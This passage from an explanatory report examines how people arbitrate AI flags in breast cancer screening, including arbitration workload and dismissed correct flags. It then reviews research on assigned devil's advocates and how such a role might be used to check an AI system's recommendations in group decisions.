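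AI halved the number of screening reads but increased arbitrations by 53%. The increase depended heavily on each centre's rules for arbitration. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations more than doubled, from 891 to 2,158. At the centre that arbitrated every proposed recall, they rose by 22%, from an already high 2,558 to 3,125.

Warren and colleagues estimate a 40% saving in reading time, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single read. Applying that assumption to the counts in the table gives about 34%. The extra arbitrations would cancel the saving only if each took as long as about 25 single reads.

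However, Kelly and colleagues note that some services use radiographers for screening reads but not for arbitration, so a service could free up radiographers and still run short of arbitrators. The tool also couldn't process 8.7% of the mammograms, mainly because the woman had implants or the set did not contain exactly four images. Those women would still need two human readers.

Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled 13 studies covering about a million screening examinations. When AI acted as an independent reader, cancer detection was about the same as with conventional double reading, while the effect on recalls varied with the threshold and the arbitration rule. They warn that replacing a reader with AI may only shift the effort to arbitration.

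A threshold can also become outdated. Kelly and colleagues ran the Google tool silently at 12 London screening sites, using thresholds based on older data. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers tightened the thresholds, which lowered the tool's rates to 6.7% and 10%. If the tool had been the second reader, most of the extra flags would have gone to arbitration.

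### Why sensitivity is only about 50%

Warren and colleagues counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram, which is the main reason the original screening appears to have missed about half of them. Of the 723 cancers, the original screening had found 352 (48.7%). Another 136 were interval cancers, and 235 were found at the next screening round.

Many of the later cancers were probably impossible to see at the time of screening. In a Swiss study, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of women with interval cancers and found nothing abnormal in 68.9% of cases. A smaller review, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, covered 46 interval cancers in a programme that used three-dimensional mammography. Radiologists judged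 41% of the earlier examinations truly negative and only 17% clear misses.

The strict count is still useful because it shows whether AI could find cancers a few years earlier. The next table splits the results by when doctors originally found the cancer. "Before" means before arbitration, when a woman counts as recalled if either reader flagged her, and "after" means the arbitrators' decision.

| | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
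|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next round | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Healthy women not recalled | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The human reader and the AI tool together flagged more than twice as many of the later cancers as two human readers did, but arbitration removed most of that advantage.

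### What the arbitrators threw out

Arbitration reduced unnecessary recalls, as screening services intend it to. A human reader and AI together would have recalled 11.8% of healthy women (about 5,300) without arbitration, compared with 3.2% (about 1,400) with it. The AI tool flagged 3,124 women who did not have cancer, and the arbitrators overruled it on 2,307 (74%) of them.

The arbitrators also overruled 93 correct flags. Of these, 13 were for cancers that the original screening had found, 28 for interval cancers and 52 for cancers found at the next round. They removed about 25 false alarms for every cancer they dismissed. That is a large net gain if all errors count equally, but a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary recall.

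The overall ratio hides a large difference between cancers found at screening and those that surfaced later. Warren and colleagues' percentages imply that the tool flagged about 332 of the 352 cancers found at screening and about 105 of the 371 later ones. The arbitrators therefore overruled about 4% of the tool's flags for cancers found at screening but about 76% for the later ones, close to the 74% they overruled for healthy women. They apparently could not tell the tool's correct flags from its false alarms when a cancer was too subtle for the original screening to catch.

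Simulations that leave out human judgment may overstate the benefit of AI. Kelly and colleagues calculated from the records of their five services that, before arbitration, a human reader and the Google tool would detect at least 17.7% more cancers than two human readers. When people arbitrated in Warren and colleagues' study, detection was 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 7.6 without it, which was not a significant difference.

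It would be unfair to treat all 93 dismissals as blunders. Warren and colleagues counted a flag as correct if the woman had cancer, even if the tool had boxed the wrong part of the breast. They could compare the boxes with the cancer's true position in 84 cases:

- In 24, the tool marked the cancer and nothing else.
- In 20, it marked the cancer but also marked other areas.
- In four, the woman had more than one cancer and the tool marked only one of them.
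- In 36, it did not mark the cancer.

In those 36 cases, arbitrators who examined the boxed area and saw nothing suspicious were right about that area. Recalling the woman might have revealed the cancer by luck, but a recall does not guarantee a diagnosis. For 13.5% of the interval cancers in the Swiss study, doctors had investigated further after the earlier screening without finding the disease.

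The other 48 dismissals are more troubling, because the tool had marked at least one cancer correctly. Several things may have led the arbitrators to overrule it. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration with AI. The tool did not analyse those earlier images, and readers may have been reassured when they saw no change. It also drew an average of 1.27 wrong boxes on the 93 overruled cases, compared with 0.52 across all women with cancer. It showed no score or reason for its marks, so the arbitrators had little to weigh beyond the box.

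AI tools often mark the wrong location on a mammogram, but how often varies. Kelly and colleagues found that when the Google tool flagged an interval cancer, it marked the precise lesion 58% of the time. The Norwegian review *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* found that an AI system's marks matched the cancer's position in 93 of 120 interval cancers (78%) to which the system had given its highest risk score. Better localisation therefore seems achievable, and it would give arbitrators more reason to take a flag seriously.

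Panels in live screening treat AI flags sceptically too. In a trial of 54,991 women, reported in Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, panels recalled 14.2% of the examinations flagged by radiologists but only 4.6% of those flagged by AI. Some of that gap may be justified, since panels should dismiss a larger share of flags from software that raises more false alarms. We cannot tell from recall rates alone how much of the scepticism was excessive.

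Warren and colleagues suggest giving the software access to earlier mammograms, displaying its confidence in each box, and telling readers afterwards which women had cancer. Feedback seems especially worth trying, because only one of the 22 readers had used AI before. The readers had practised on 100 cases with known answers, but they did not learn the outcomes of the cases they arbitrated.

### When a radiologist checks the AI's reading

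When the AI reads first, a radiologist makes the final decision on every mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement with 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists served as second readers for every case and could see the first reader's marks. A random half of the first readings came from a commercial AI system and the rest from one of five other radiologists. The researchers also randomised whether the second reader knew if the marks came from the AI or a radiologist. All marks appeared as identical boxes, so their appearance did not reveal their source.

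In Sossavi and colleagues' study, the final decision was correct for 80.8% of breasts when AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. The AI's false alarms were the main cause of the difference. On its own, the AI had a specificity of 71.5%, compared with an average of 84.5% for the radiologists who read first. The researchers had set its threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity, so a stricter threshold might have changed the result.

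The AI made more errors than the human first readers, but the second readers corrected its errors more readily. After controlling for whether the first reading was right, Sossavi and colleagues found that the odds of a correct final decision were 2.14 times as high when the AI read first. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so this does not mean that the second readers were right twice as often.

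Sossavi and colleagues interpret this as well-informed scepticism, since the second readers had seen figures on the AI's performance. Alternatively, the AI's mistakes may have been easier to recognise. Second readers rejected 63% of its false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits, 46% of those on tiny ones and only 21% of those on benign masses. If software makes more obvious mistakes than a colleague does, people will correct it more often even if they trust both equally.

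Telling second readers whether the first reader was AI or human also helped. They corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew and in 13.6% when they did not. These figures combine both kinds of first reader, so they don't show that being told the first reader was AI made the difference. They also appear to be shares of all cases, not just those with an error, so they are not comparable with the correction rates given earlier. Still, disclosure was assigned at random and takes almost no effort.

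Encouraging scepticism could also lead readers to reject good advice. Second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, seven with disclosure and six without. There is no sign that disclosure greatly increased these dismissals, but 13 cases are too few to rule out a modest increase.

In the published table of outcomes, second readers reversed 213 of 446 wrong first readings (48%) and 68 of 1,314 right ones (5%). These are the two rates that matter for a challenger, but they are approximate because the table's totals do not quite match the accuracy figures for the two kinds of first reader. Of the 45 cancers that remained undetected at the end, the first reader had missed 32. As in the mammography and brain-scan experiments described earlier, people were better at removing false alarms than at finding what the previous reader had overlooked.

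The comparisons in this study are more trustworthy than the absolute rates, because nearly four in ten of the women had cancer and radiologists flag more when cancer is common. In a separate experiment, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists flagged 59% of 758 examinations in a set with many cancers, while the original screening radiologists had flagged only 34% of them. The second readers in Sossavi and colleagues' study also had no earlier mammograms to consult. Adjusted to ordinary cancer rates, their decisions would mean recalling 20.8% of women when AI read first and 16.8% when a radiologist did, compared with about 4% in the London study. One co-author works for the company that makes the AI system.

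### AI as an extra reader

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, a study of 10,889 women in north-east Scotland. Two people read each woman's mammograms in the normal way, without seeing the AI's results, and found 106 cancers. The AI flagged 1,345 women whom these readers had decided not to recall. Two or three senior readers reviewed each of these cases with the AI's marks visible and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer.

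Because this was a real service, the 11 women were diagnosed earlier than they otherwise would have been. Seven had invasive cancers and four had an early form confined to the milk ducts. Four of the 11 cases had already gone through arbitration, so the AI flag led the service to reopen a decision that people had already discussed. A second reader who reads the scans before arbitration cannot prompt that kind of review.

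Reading work rose by 6% and recalls by 11.3%. The extra recalls found cancer about as often as routine ones, in 20% of women compared with 21.9%. A stricter threshold would have cut the reviews from 1,345 to 896 and the extra recalls from 55 to 45, while missing only one of the 11 cancers.

Senior readers spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of the reviews. Their most common reason for dismissing a flag, given in 54% of cases, was that nothing notable had changed since an earlier mammogram. De Vries and colleagues take this as evidence that experienced readers can critically assess AI flags and quickly override them. That may be right, but GEMINI's three-year follow-up is not complete, so although the study shows how many misses the extra reader corrected, nobody yet knows how many of the 1,290 women whose flags were dismissed had cancer. Warren and colleagues' arbitrators also dismissed many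 false alarms efficiently, but later diagnoses showed that some of the flags they dismissed were cancers.

A German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), found a similar number of extra cancers using a slightly different method. Two radiologists read mammograms from 15,356 women without seeing the AI's results. The examinations they found suspicious then went to a consensus meeting, along with every examination the software had given its highest risk score.

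| | GEMINI | Lehnen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found without AI | 106 | 105 |
| Extra cancers found with AI | 11 | 10 |
| Extra cases for a panel to review | 1,345 | 861 |
| Extra women recalled | 55 | 149 |
| Extra recalls per extra cancer | 5 | 15 |

Panels in both studies reviewed roughly a hundred additional cases to find one more cancer. The German panel recalled far more women for each cancer, which could reflect a different AI system, different patients or a panel less willing to dismiss flags. All nine extra invasive cancers in the German study were of a low-risk type, so the benefit of finding them early is less certain. The software also missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. Lehnen and colleagues conclude that screening still needs human readers.

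A service can also reserve prompts for the most suspicious cases. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a "safety net" that alerted German radiologists when they had judged a mammogram normal but the AI had rated it highly suspicious. Among 260,739 women in the AI group, the alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or one for every 11 alerts. GEMINI's panel found far fewer cancers per case reviewed, but its extra reader saw only cases that had passed the whole routine process, whereas the other radiologist in Germany might have caught some of the 204 cancers without the alert.

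Adding AI to two human readers may not be worth the money. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection in the UK breast screening programme* modelled a group of 100,000 women. Using AI alongside both readers gave the greatest health benefit but was not cost-effective, while replacing one reader with AI was. Replacing both readers was the best value in the model, but it would remove the human check.

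GEMINI's main proposal is meant to avoid this trade-off. The AI would replace the second reader when it agreed with the first that a mammogram was normal, and would still trigger a review when people decided not to recall a woman it had flagged. De Vries and colleagues estimate that this would find 10.4% more cancers than routine reading, with almost the same number of recalls and up to 31% less reading. If three people had to review each flag instead of one, the saving would fall to 19%. They tested the extra reviews in practice but only simulated replacing the second reader. The estimate therefore assumes that first readers would work just as carefully if they knew that no colleague would check most of the mammograms after them. Some of the co-authors worked for the AI's developers.

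### What carries over to other work

Some of these findings should apply well beyond medicine. Replacing a second reader with software saves reading time but creates disagreements, and the organisation needs enough qualified people to settle them. The organisation should estimate that workload from a trial with its own cases and threshold. The trial also needs real arbitrators, because the software's correct warnings are of little use if arbitrators reject them. Other organisations can easily tell second readers whether the first opinion came from AI, but the evidence for doing so comes from only four second readers.

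The readers' scepticism may not carry over to settings where software is nearly always right, as in the control-room experiments. Only about one in eight of the women the Google tool flagged had cancer, and 93% of the arbitrations in Warren and colleagues' study concerned healthy women, so arbitrators had good reason to assume that a flag was a false alarm. People in the other settings expect the software to be right, so the screening results provide little reassurance about automation bias there.

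The London arbitrators were also unusually experienced. On average, they read 6,000 examinations a year and had done the job for 13.5 years. A manager who reviews a few AI-ranked job applications each month has far less practice telling a good recommendation from a bad one.

The hardest feature of breast screening to reproduce elsewhere is the evidence that eventually shows whether a decision was right. Women stay in the screening programme whether or not a panel recalls them, so later diagnoses reveal cancers that the panel dismissed. An employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, so if a reviewer overturns the software's recommendation to hire someone, the employer may never find out whether the software was right. Besides planting old cases with known outcomes, the employer could follow a small random sample of the overturned recommendations where a mistake would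 do little harm.

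## The assigned devil's advocate in human groups

Double reading works partly because two people who read the same mammogram sometimes independently reach different verdicts. A committee choosing a supplier or a new manager may have no such disagreement. Once its members have discussed the options and favour one, they have little reason to argue against it, so a devil's advocate is assigned to do so.

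The experiments below tested people arguing with people, without AI recommendations. But they show how an assigned opponent can affect a group that already leans one way, as many groups will after reading an AI system's advice.

### Origins of the role

The Catholic Church introduced the role of devil's advocate in 1587, according to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions*, to avoid learning too late that a saint had behaved badly. God's advocate might argue for making someone a saint, and the devil's advocate argued against it, for example by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. The Church dropped the traditional position in 1983, when it streamlined the process. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. It heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant. Unlike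 the old advocates, Hitchens believed what he was arguing, and much of the later research is about how much that difference matters.

The psychologist Irving Janis gave a modern reason for the role in his theory of groupthink, the excessive pursuit of agreement within a group. *Creating contrarian teams*, by Sunstein and Hastie, recounts that Janis thought President Kennedy had used a devil's advocate well during the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy gave the job to his brother Robert, the Attorney General, who seemed to break up a premature consensus. One success is weak evidence, and *Alive and well after 25 years*, a review of groupthink research, cites an earlier review in which most studies only partly supported the theory. Still, an advocate could be useful even if Janis was wrong about why groups agree too soon.

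### How the procedure works

Organisations and researchers vary the details, but a typical session might run as follows:

1. The chair assigns one member to argue against the group's preferred option and tells the others. INTHEBLACK's *Getting devil's advocate roles right* passes on advice to appoint at least two advocates in groups of seven or more.
2. The advocate receives the same material as everyone else, plus instructions. In an experiment described by Roberto (2012), in *Devil's Advocates*, the advocate had to question the group's assumptions, test its reasoning and push members to think differently.
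3. The group discusses the case until it leans towards an option, and the advocate then argues against that option.
4. The group answers each objection with evidence, changes its plan or chooses something else.
5. The group makes the decision. The advocate can influence it but has no veto.

Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001), in *Confirmation bias in group information seeking and its implications for decision making*, report that once groups have made a preliminary decision, they favour information that supports it. The bias is stronger when members agree and when the leader is directive. An advocate is therefore most useful between the preliminary and final decisions, and groups with a directive leader probably need one more than most.

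Groups can easily neglect the fourth step. Sunstein and Hastie point out that advocates have done their job even if they let the others refute every argument, so they have little incentive to press a point. A group that has to write down each objection and its answer will find it harder to treat the exercise as a formality.

Dialectical inquiry is a related method in which someone argues for a complete alternative instead of only criticising the favoured plan. If a hospital plans to buy new scheduling software, a devil's advocate would list the reasons it might fail. In dialectical inquiry, a member or subgroup might propose keeping the old software and hiring two more schedulers, and the group would debate both plans.

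Considering a full counter-plan need not slow a group down. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave a complex planning task to 25 groups. Those using devil's advocacy identified better assumptions but took longer to produce plans than those using dialectical inquiry, which includes a counter-plan. Perhaps it is quicker to adapt a rival plan than to rebuild the original after a series of objections.

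### Why an assigned opponent might help

People find it hard to contradict a unanimous group. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, and that one challenger frees others to speak even if the challenger is wrong. An assigned advocate can be the first to object with less social risk than a volunteer, because everyone knows that objecting is the job. The advocate may also push the group to look for evidence against its preferred option that it would otherwise tend to neglect.

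An advocate might also bring out facts that only one member knows. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the group has enough information to identify the best option, but each member's own information favors a worse one. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked groups of three to choose a long-distance pilot for an airline from four candidates, each with ten attributes.

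| Candidate | What each member sees | What the three know together |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and D (each) | 4 strengths, 2 weaknesses | 4 strengths, 6 weaknesses |
| C | 3 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 7 strengths, 3 weaknesses |

All three group members know the same four strengths of candidate A, but each knows two weaknesses that the others don't. They all know candidate C's three weaknesses, but six of C's seven strengths are split among them, two each. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that 87% of the 71 students who saw the full profiles chose C, compared with 11% of the 83 who saw only one member's share of the information.

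Discussion doesn't reliably solve the problem. Any of the three members can mention a fact they all know, but a fact only one of them knows has to come from that person. People also tend to repeat points that support their own preference. Across the hidden profile groups in this experiment, members mentioned 79% of the facts they shared and 55% of those only one of them knew.

The example also shows a limit of arguing against a single option. An advocate told to attack candidate A might uncover all six weaknesses, but the group could then switch to B, which still looks better than C to every member. Dialectical inquiry would help only if the counter-proposal happened to be C. The advocate would do better to ask what each member knows about every candidate, including those nobody favours.

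### Experiments with a correct answer

The pilot task shows how much genuine disagreement helps a group. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues recorded each student's preference, then formed groups whose members agreed or disagreed. They analysed 135 groups.

| Preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, but all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
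| Members disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| All members had the full information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when nobody began with the right answer, C. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for those that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 54%. They also discussed C more, which largely explained their better decisions. A single dissenter improved decisions as much as a three-way split did.

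The improvement from 7% to 26% only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers could not assign people to groups entirely at random because they needed particular combinations of preferences. Even so, the result provides a baseline for judging an assigned advocate. When group members sincerely disagreed but all initially preferred a wrong candidate, about three-quarters of groups still chose wrongly.

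In *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making* (2006), Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tried to create the same benefit by assigning roles. They asked 28 groups of three students to make four decisions, such as which flat to rent or which manager to hire. In half the groups, each member spent three minutes arguing for an assigned option and against the others. Members then swapped options twice, so that each had defended all three, and the group had four minutes to finish the discussion and decide. The other groups talked freely. Assigning roles this way was closer to dialectical inquiry than to ordinary devil's advocacy, because every option had a defender.

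The roles brought out more information. Groups that used them mentioned 44% of the facts known to only one member, compared with 38% in free discussion, and their share rose from 37% on the first decision to 49% on the fourth. But these groups made no better decisions. On the three hidden profile tasks, groups overall found the best option only 7% of the time, and never unless at least one member had preferred it beforehand. They nearly always chose the option most members had wanted at the start.

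Greitemeyer and colleagues suspect that members heard the new facts but discounted them. In an earlier experiment by two of them, people formed a preference from partial information and then read an invented discussion containing all the facts. Most kept their original, wrong choice because they judged the facts supporting it to be more credible and important. Skitka's participants in the engine fire scenario showed no such general attachment to the computer's advice, but they had not formed a preference first. An advocate may therefore persuade members more easily before they commit themselves, although the usual procedure waits until the group has an option for the advocate to attack.

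Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) report a more encouraging result in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, which tested a conventional devil's advocate with a murder mystery. Each member of a group had some of the clues needed to identify the culprit. Groups with an advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more affective conflict, or personal friction. Waddell and colleagues warn that this friction could make a decision harder to carry out, and they recommend the technique only for teams with a strong habit of critical but constructive discussion.

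We don't know exactly what these advocates did right because, according to Roberto, the researchers did not observe them during the experiment. The advocates may have drawn out missing clues or just kept people talking longer. Based on his other research, Roberto believes that advocates do more good by getting people to explore new options than by finding flaws in existing ones. Chief Learning Officer's *Cultivating Constructive Devil's Advocates* gives similar advice. Both describe something fairly close to dialectical inquiry.

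The two experiments' results may differ because of how strongly participants leaned towards the wrong answer. In Greitemeyer and colleagues' hidden profile tasks, all three members started with the same wrong preference in 76% of cases. Waddell and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit they found might shrink if members' initial information were more misleading. Greitemeyer and colleagues also had only 14 groups using each method, which gave them about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized improvement.

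Another drawback of hidden profile tasks is that researchers design them so that nearly everyone starts out wrong. The tasks therefore show how often a challenge corrects a bad choice, but not how often it spoils a good one. Greitemeyer and colleagues' fourth decision is an exception, because each member's information already pointed to the best option. Groups chose that option 89% of the time, and there was no significant sign that arguing for assigned options led them astray. However, with so few groups, a false overturn rate of several per cent could easily have gone unnoticed.

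### Experiments on business strategy

Much of the older research used strategic planning problems, which have no single right answer, so researchers assessed the quality of a group's recommendations and the assumptions behind them. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and ordinary consensus in a 1986 paper. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, say that research to that point showed both forms of structured conflict led to better strategic decisions than consensus did. In their own data, groups using either method produced better recommendations and assumptions than their average member, while consensus groups did not, which may help explain the difference.

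Techniques such as devil's advocacy seem to work better as people gain experience with them. As evidence, Greitemeyer and colleagues cite *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989), which followed middle managers who did strategic planning in their jobs. Greitemeyer and colleagues also found that students drew out more unshared facts by the fourth decision, so testing a group only once may understate how well the method works.

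Schwenk combined the results of many such experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. Greitemeyer and colleagues cite it as evidence that these techniques generally improve group decisions. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) describe it more narrowly, as showing that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who were not.

According to Greitemeyer and colleagues, the earlier group experiments gave every member the same information, so an advocate could have improved the decisions simply by making each person think harder about what they already knew. This seriously weakens the research as evidence that advocates help groups pool their knowledge. It is much less of a problem for someone deciding alone with the evidence on screen beside an AI recommendation. That person only needs to look properly at the evidence, and the older experiments suggest that hearing the opposing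 case can help.

### Effects on information search and ideas

Assigned advocates look weakest in other experiments, which measured how people thought or what they looked for, not whether they reached a good decision.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, tested 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations in groups of three. In some groups all the members favoured the same option, and in others they disagreed. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. The researchers then measured how strongly the groups preferred information that supported their favourite option. Genuine disagreement prevented this bias better than the advocate did, partly because it made groups less confident. In a summary of their research programme, Frey and Schulz-Hardt add that an advocate also reduced the bias, but by less.

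Nemeth compared assigned and authentic dissent more directly in two experiments, which she describes in Spirituality & Health. In one, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. All initially favoured a low sum. The messages from the others were pre-programmed. In some groups, one "member" argued for high compensation as a sincere opinion. In others, the same member made identical arguments after the experimenter appeared to ask that member to play devil's advocate.

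Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the supposedly sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts in defence of their original position. The exercise seems to have helped them convince themselves that they had been right, when an organisation would want them to question their position.

The follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether it helps if the advocate believes what they are saying. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the experimenters typed the same scripted objections every time. The accomplice appeared either as a sincere dissenter or as a devil's advocate whose real opinion was unknown, opposed to the script, or in line with it. Participants then suggested as many solutions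 as they could. They produced more and better ones after hearing the sincere dissenter than after hearing any of the advocates, including the one known to agree with the script.

These experiments were well controlled because the dissenters made the same arguments in each condition. But the "authentic" dissenters were also following a script, so the results show the effect of believing that a dissenter is sincere. Being assigned the role apparently weakened the arguments even when people knew the dissenter believed them. Nemeth suggests that people interact differently with someone playing a role, partly because they cannot change that person's mind.

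However, producing creative solutions to an open problem differs from judging whether a recommendation is right. Scripted messages also rule out a possible advantage of assigning an advocate, who may find better arguments with time to prepare than a colleague who merely has doubts.

### When acted dissent is worth having

Sunstein and Hastie conclude that organisations should encourage real dissent instead of appointing devil's advocates. Group members know that the advocate's role is an exercise, so they discount what the advocate says, and the advocate has little reason to argue hard. Sunstein and Hastie suggest giving roles to experts with different knowledge, or including people who sincerely favour different options before the discussion starts.

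This is good advice where the organisation can choose the group for a particular decision and find out beforehand what people think. But management boards and hospital teams mostly have fixed members who make many decisions together. As Schulz-Hardt and colleagues acknowledge in the pilot study, nobody can change the membership every time everyone agrees, so such groups need a substitute. They often have to choose between an assigned advocate and no opposition. Between those two, the murder mystery and strategy experiments favour the advocate, although Nemeth's results favour a sincere dissenter over both.

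One experiment suggests that a devil's advocate works better in groups that already have genuine dissent. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or even invest more in it. Groups of three repeatedly divided money between two options. Some groups had started out in agreement and others in disagreement, and some of each had a devil's advocate. The tendency to escalate fell in groups that had both genuine disagreement and an advocate. In this experiment, the advocate seems to have amplified real doubts, perhaps by making the doubters feel free to voice them.

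Less escalation does not always mean a better decision, because persisting can be reasonable when circumstances are likely to improve. Nearly all of this evidence also comes from temporary groups in laboratories. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, notes that there is less research on advocates inside real organisations, where an advocate may have to contradict their own manager and then keep working with them.

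### Adding an advocate when an AI has made a recommendation

Applying these findings to AI advice means extrapolating, but the pilot task shows how an AI system could create a hidden profile. Suppose the airline gives its system only the information that all three committee members share. In this shared information, candidates A, B and D each have four strengths and no weaknesses, while C has one strength and three weaknesses. The system would reasonably rank C last. Each member's notes would seem to confirm this ranking, although their combined notes would contain the evidence to overturn it.

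An advocate who looked only at the system's inputs and output would find little wrong with the ranking. It is more useful to ask each member of the group what they know that the system was never given. A recruiter may have spoken to a referee, or a nurse may know that a patient cannot manage the recommended treatment at home. This question is also useful when the system has flagged nothing.

The chair also has to decide whether the advocate should argue against the AI's recommendation or the group's own view. This choice affects what the advocate does only when the group disagrees with the AI.

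| Advocate's target | If the group agrees with the AI | If the group disagrees with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The group's view | Challenges the AI's advice too | Defends the AI's advice |
| The AI's advice | Challenges the group's view too | Supports the group, whose view goes unchallenged |

Telling the advocate to attack the group's view is usually better than telling them to attack the algorithm's prediction, because it guards against rejecting good advice as well as accepting bad advice. The main exception is a group that is divided or has no view yet. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment on reoffending, some groups settled their disagreements by following the algorithm. An advocate who attacked the prediction at that point could at least stop the group from using it as a tie-breaker.

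When the AI is usually right and the group usually agrees with it, the advocate will mostly argue for the wrong answer. As the earlier arithmetic showed, even a low rate of false overturns can then cancel the benefit of the corrections. No experiment on human advocates has measured corrections and false overturns well enough to tell whether this would happen. It therefore makes sense to save the role for decisions where a missed error would do much more harm than a false overturn, or where there is a specific reason to think the system lacked important information.

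A trusted AI system may also push everyone towards the same answer, as the information in Greitemeyer and colleagues' tasks did. In those tasks, the assigned roles brought out facts without changing decisions. Asking members to record their own judgments before they see the AI's output could help preserve some genuine disagreement. If a member then disagrees with the recommendation, the chair should ask that person to explain why, without calling them the devil's advocate. Nemeth's results suggest that the label would make the others take the same arguments less seriously.

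## Does rotating the challenge role help?

Managers are often advised to rotate the role of devil's advocate rather than give it to the same person every time. The advice is plausible, but it rests mostly on experience, and rotation has drawbacks.

### The case for passing the role round

People may stop listening to a permanent critic. The management publication Chief Talent Officer cites Henry Wallich, a US Federal Reserve governor who complained in the 1970s that his repeated dissents over inflation had become ineffective. It describes rotating the role as a way to avoid this "broken record" problem, and cites Kevin Lofton, a hospital chief executive who did this within his management team.

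Wallich is an imperfect comparison because he was a sincere dissenter who kept taking the same side on the same issue, so his colleagues could predict his argument. A devil's advocate attacks whatever the group favours, so the argument changes with each decision. Colleagues can predict only that the advocate will object, and they can predict that just as well when the role rotates. Rotation therefore can't stop people from discounting assigned dissent, as Nemeth found they do. At best, it keeps them from increasingly discounting one person's objections.

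Rotating the role may also protect the challenger from resentment. Paul DeNicola of the accounting firm PwC, quoted in Corporate Board Member's *Should Boards Use The ‘Devil’s Advocate’ Strategy?*, warns against letting anyone become known as the "chronic dissenter". The consultancy Chaco Canyon recommends rotating the members of what it calls a Curmudgeon Team, to limit damage to their relationships with colleagues. The worry is realistic, since Waddell and colleagues found that advocates increased personal friction. Rotation spreads that friction and may reduce it, because people who know their own turn is coming have a reason to be civil.

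Rotation also gives everyone practice at challenging, and members with different expertise will raise different objections to a proposal. Someone who has had to argue against an AI system's recommendation may check the next one more carefully, even after passing the role to someone else. A permanent advocate can end up repeating the same few objections, which the group learns to answer without thinking.

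### How the advice reached boardrooms

Lists of remedies for groupthink, which go back to Irving Janis, often include a devil's advocate. Janis recommended having one at every meeting where a group weighs its options, but the same person could do the job each time. Some teaching materials now specify a rotating advocate. In Janis's best-known example, the Cuban missile crisis, one man held the role. Groupthink theory also offers little support for rotation. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, reports that experiments had adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables.

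Rotating the challenge role is now standard advice for boards. *Corporate Board Member* recommends rotating it among directors, explaining why a particular decision needs it, and discussing afterwards what the challenge revealed. Schwartz, in *Devil's Advocate*, advises charities to give the role to a different team member for each significant decision, but to skip anyone unlikely to push back.

Rich Fields of Russell Reynolds Associates, also quoted by Corporate Board Member, thinks most board decisions don't require an appointed devil's advocate. He suggests asking whether anyone has questions or a perspective the board hasn't heard. This is easier than rotating the role, but it relies on people volunteering objections, which they may not do when everyone else seems to agree.

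### The case for keeping one advocate

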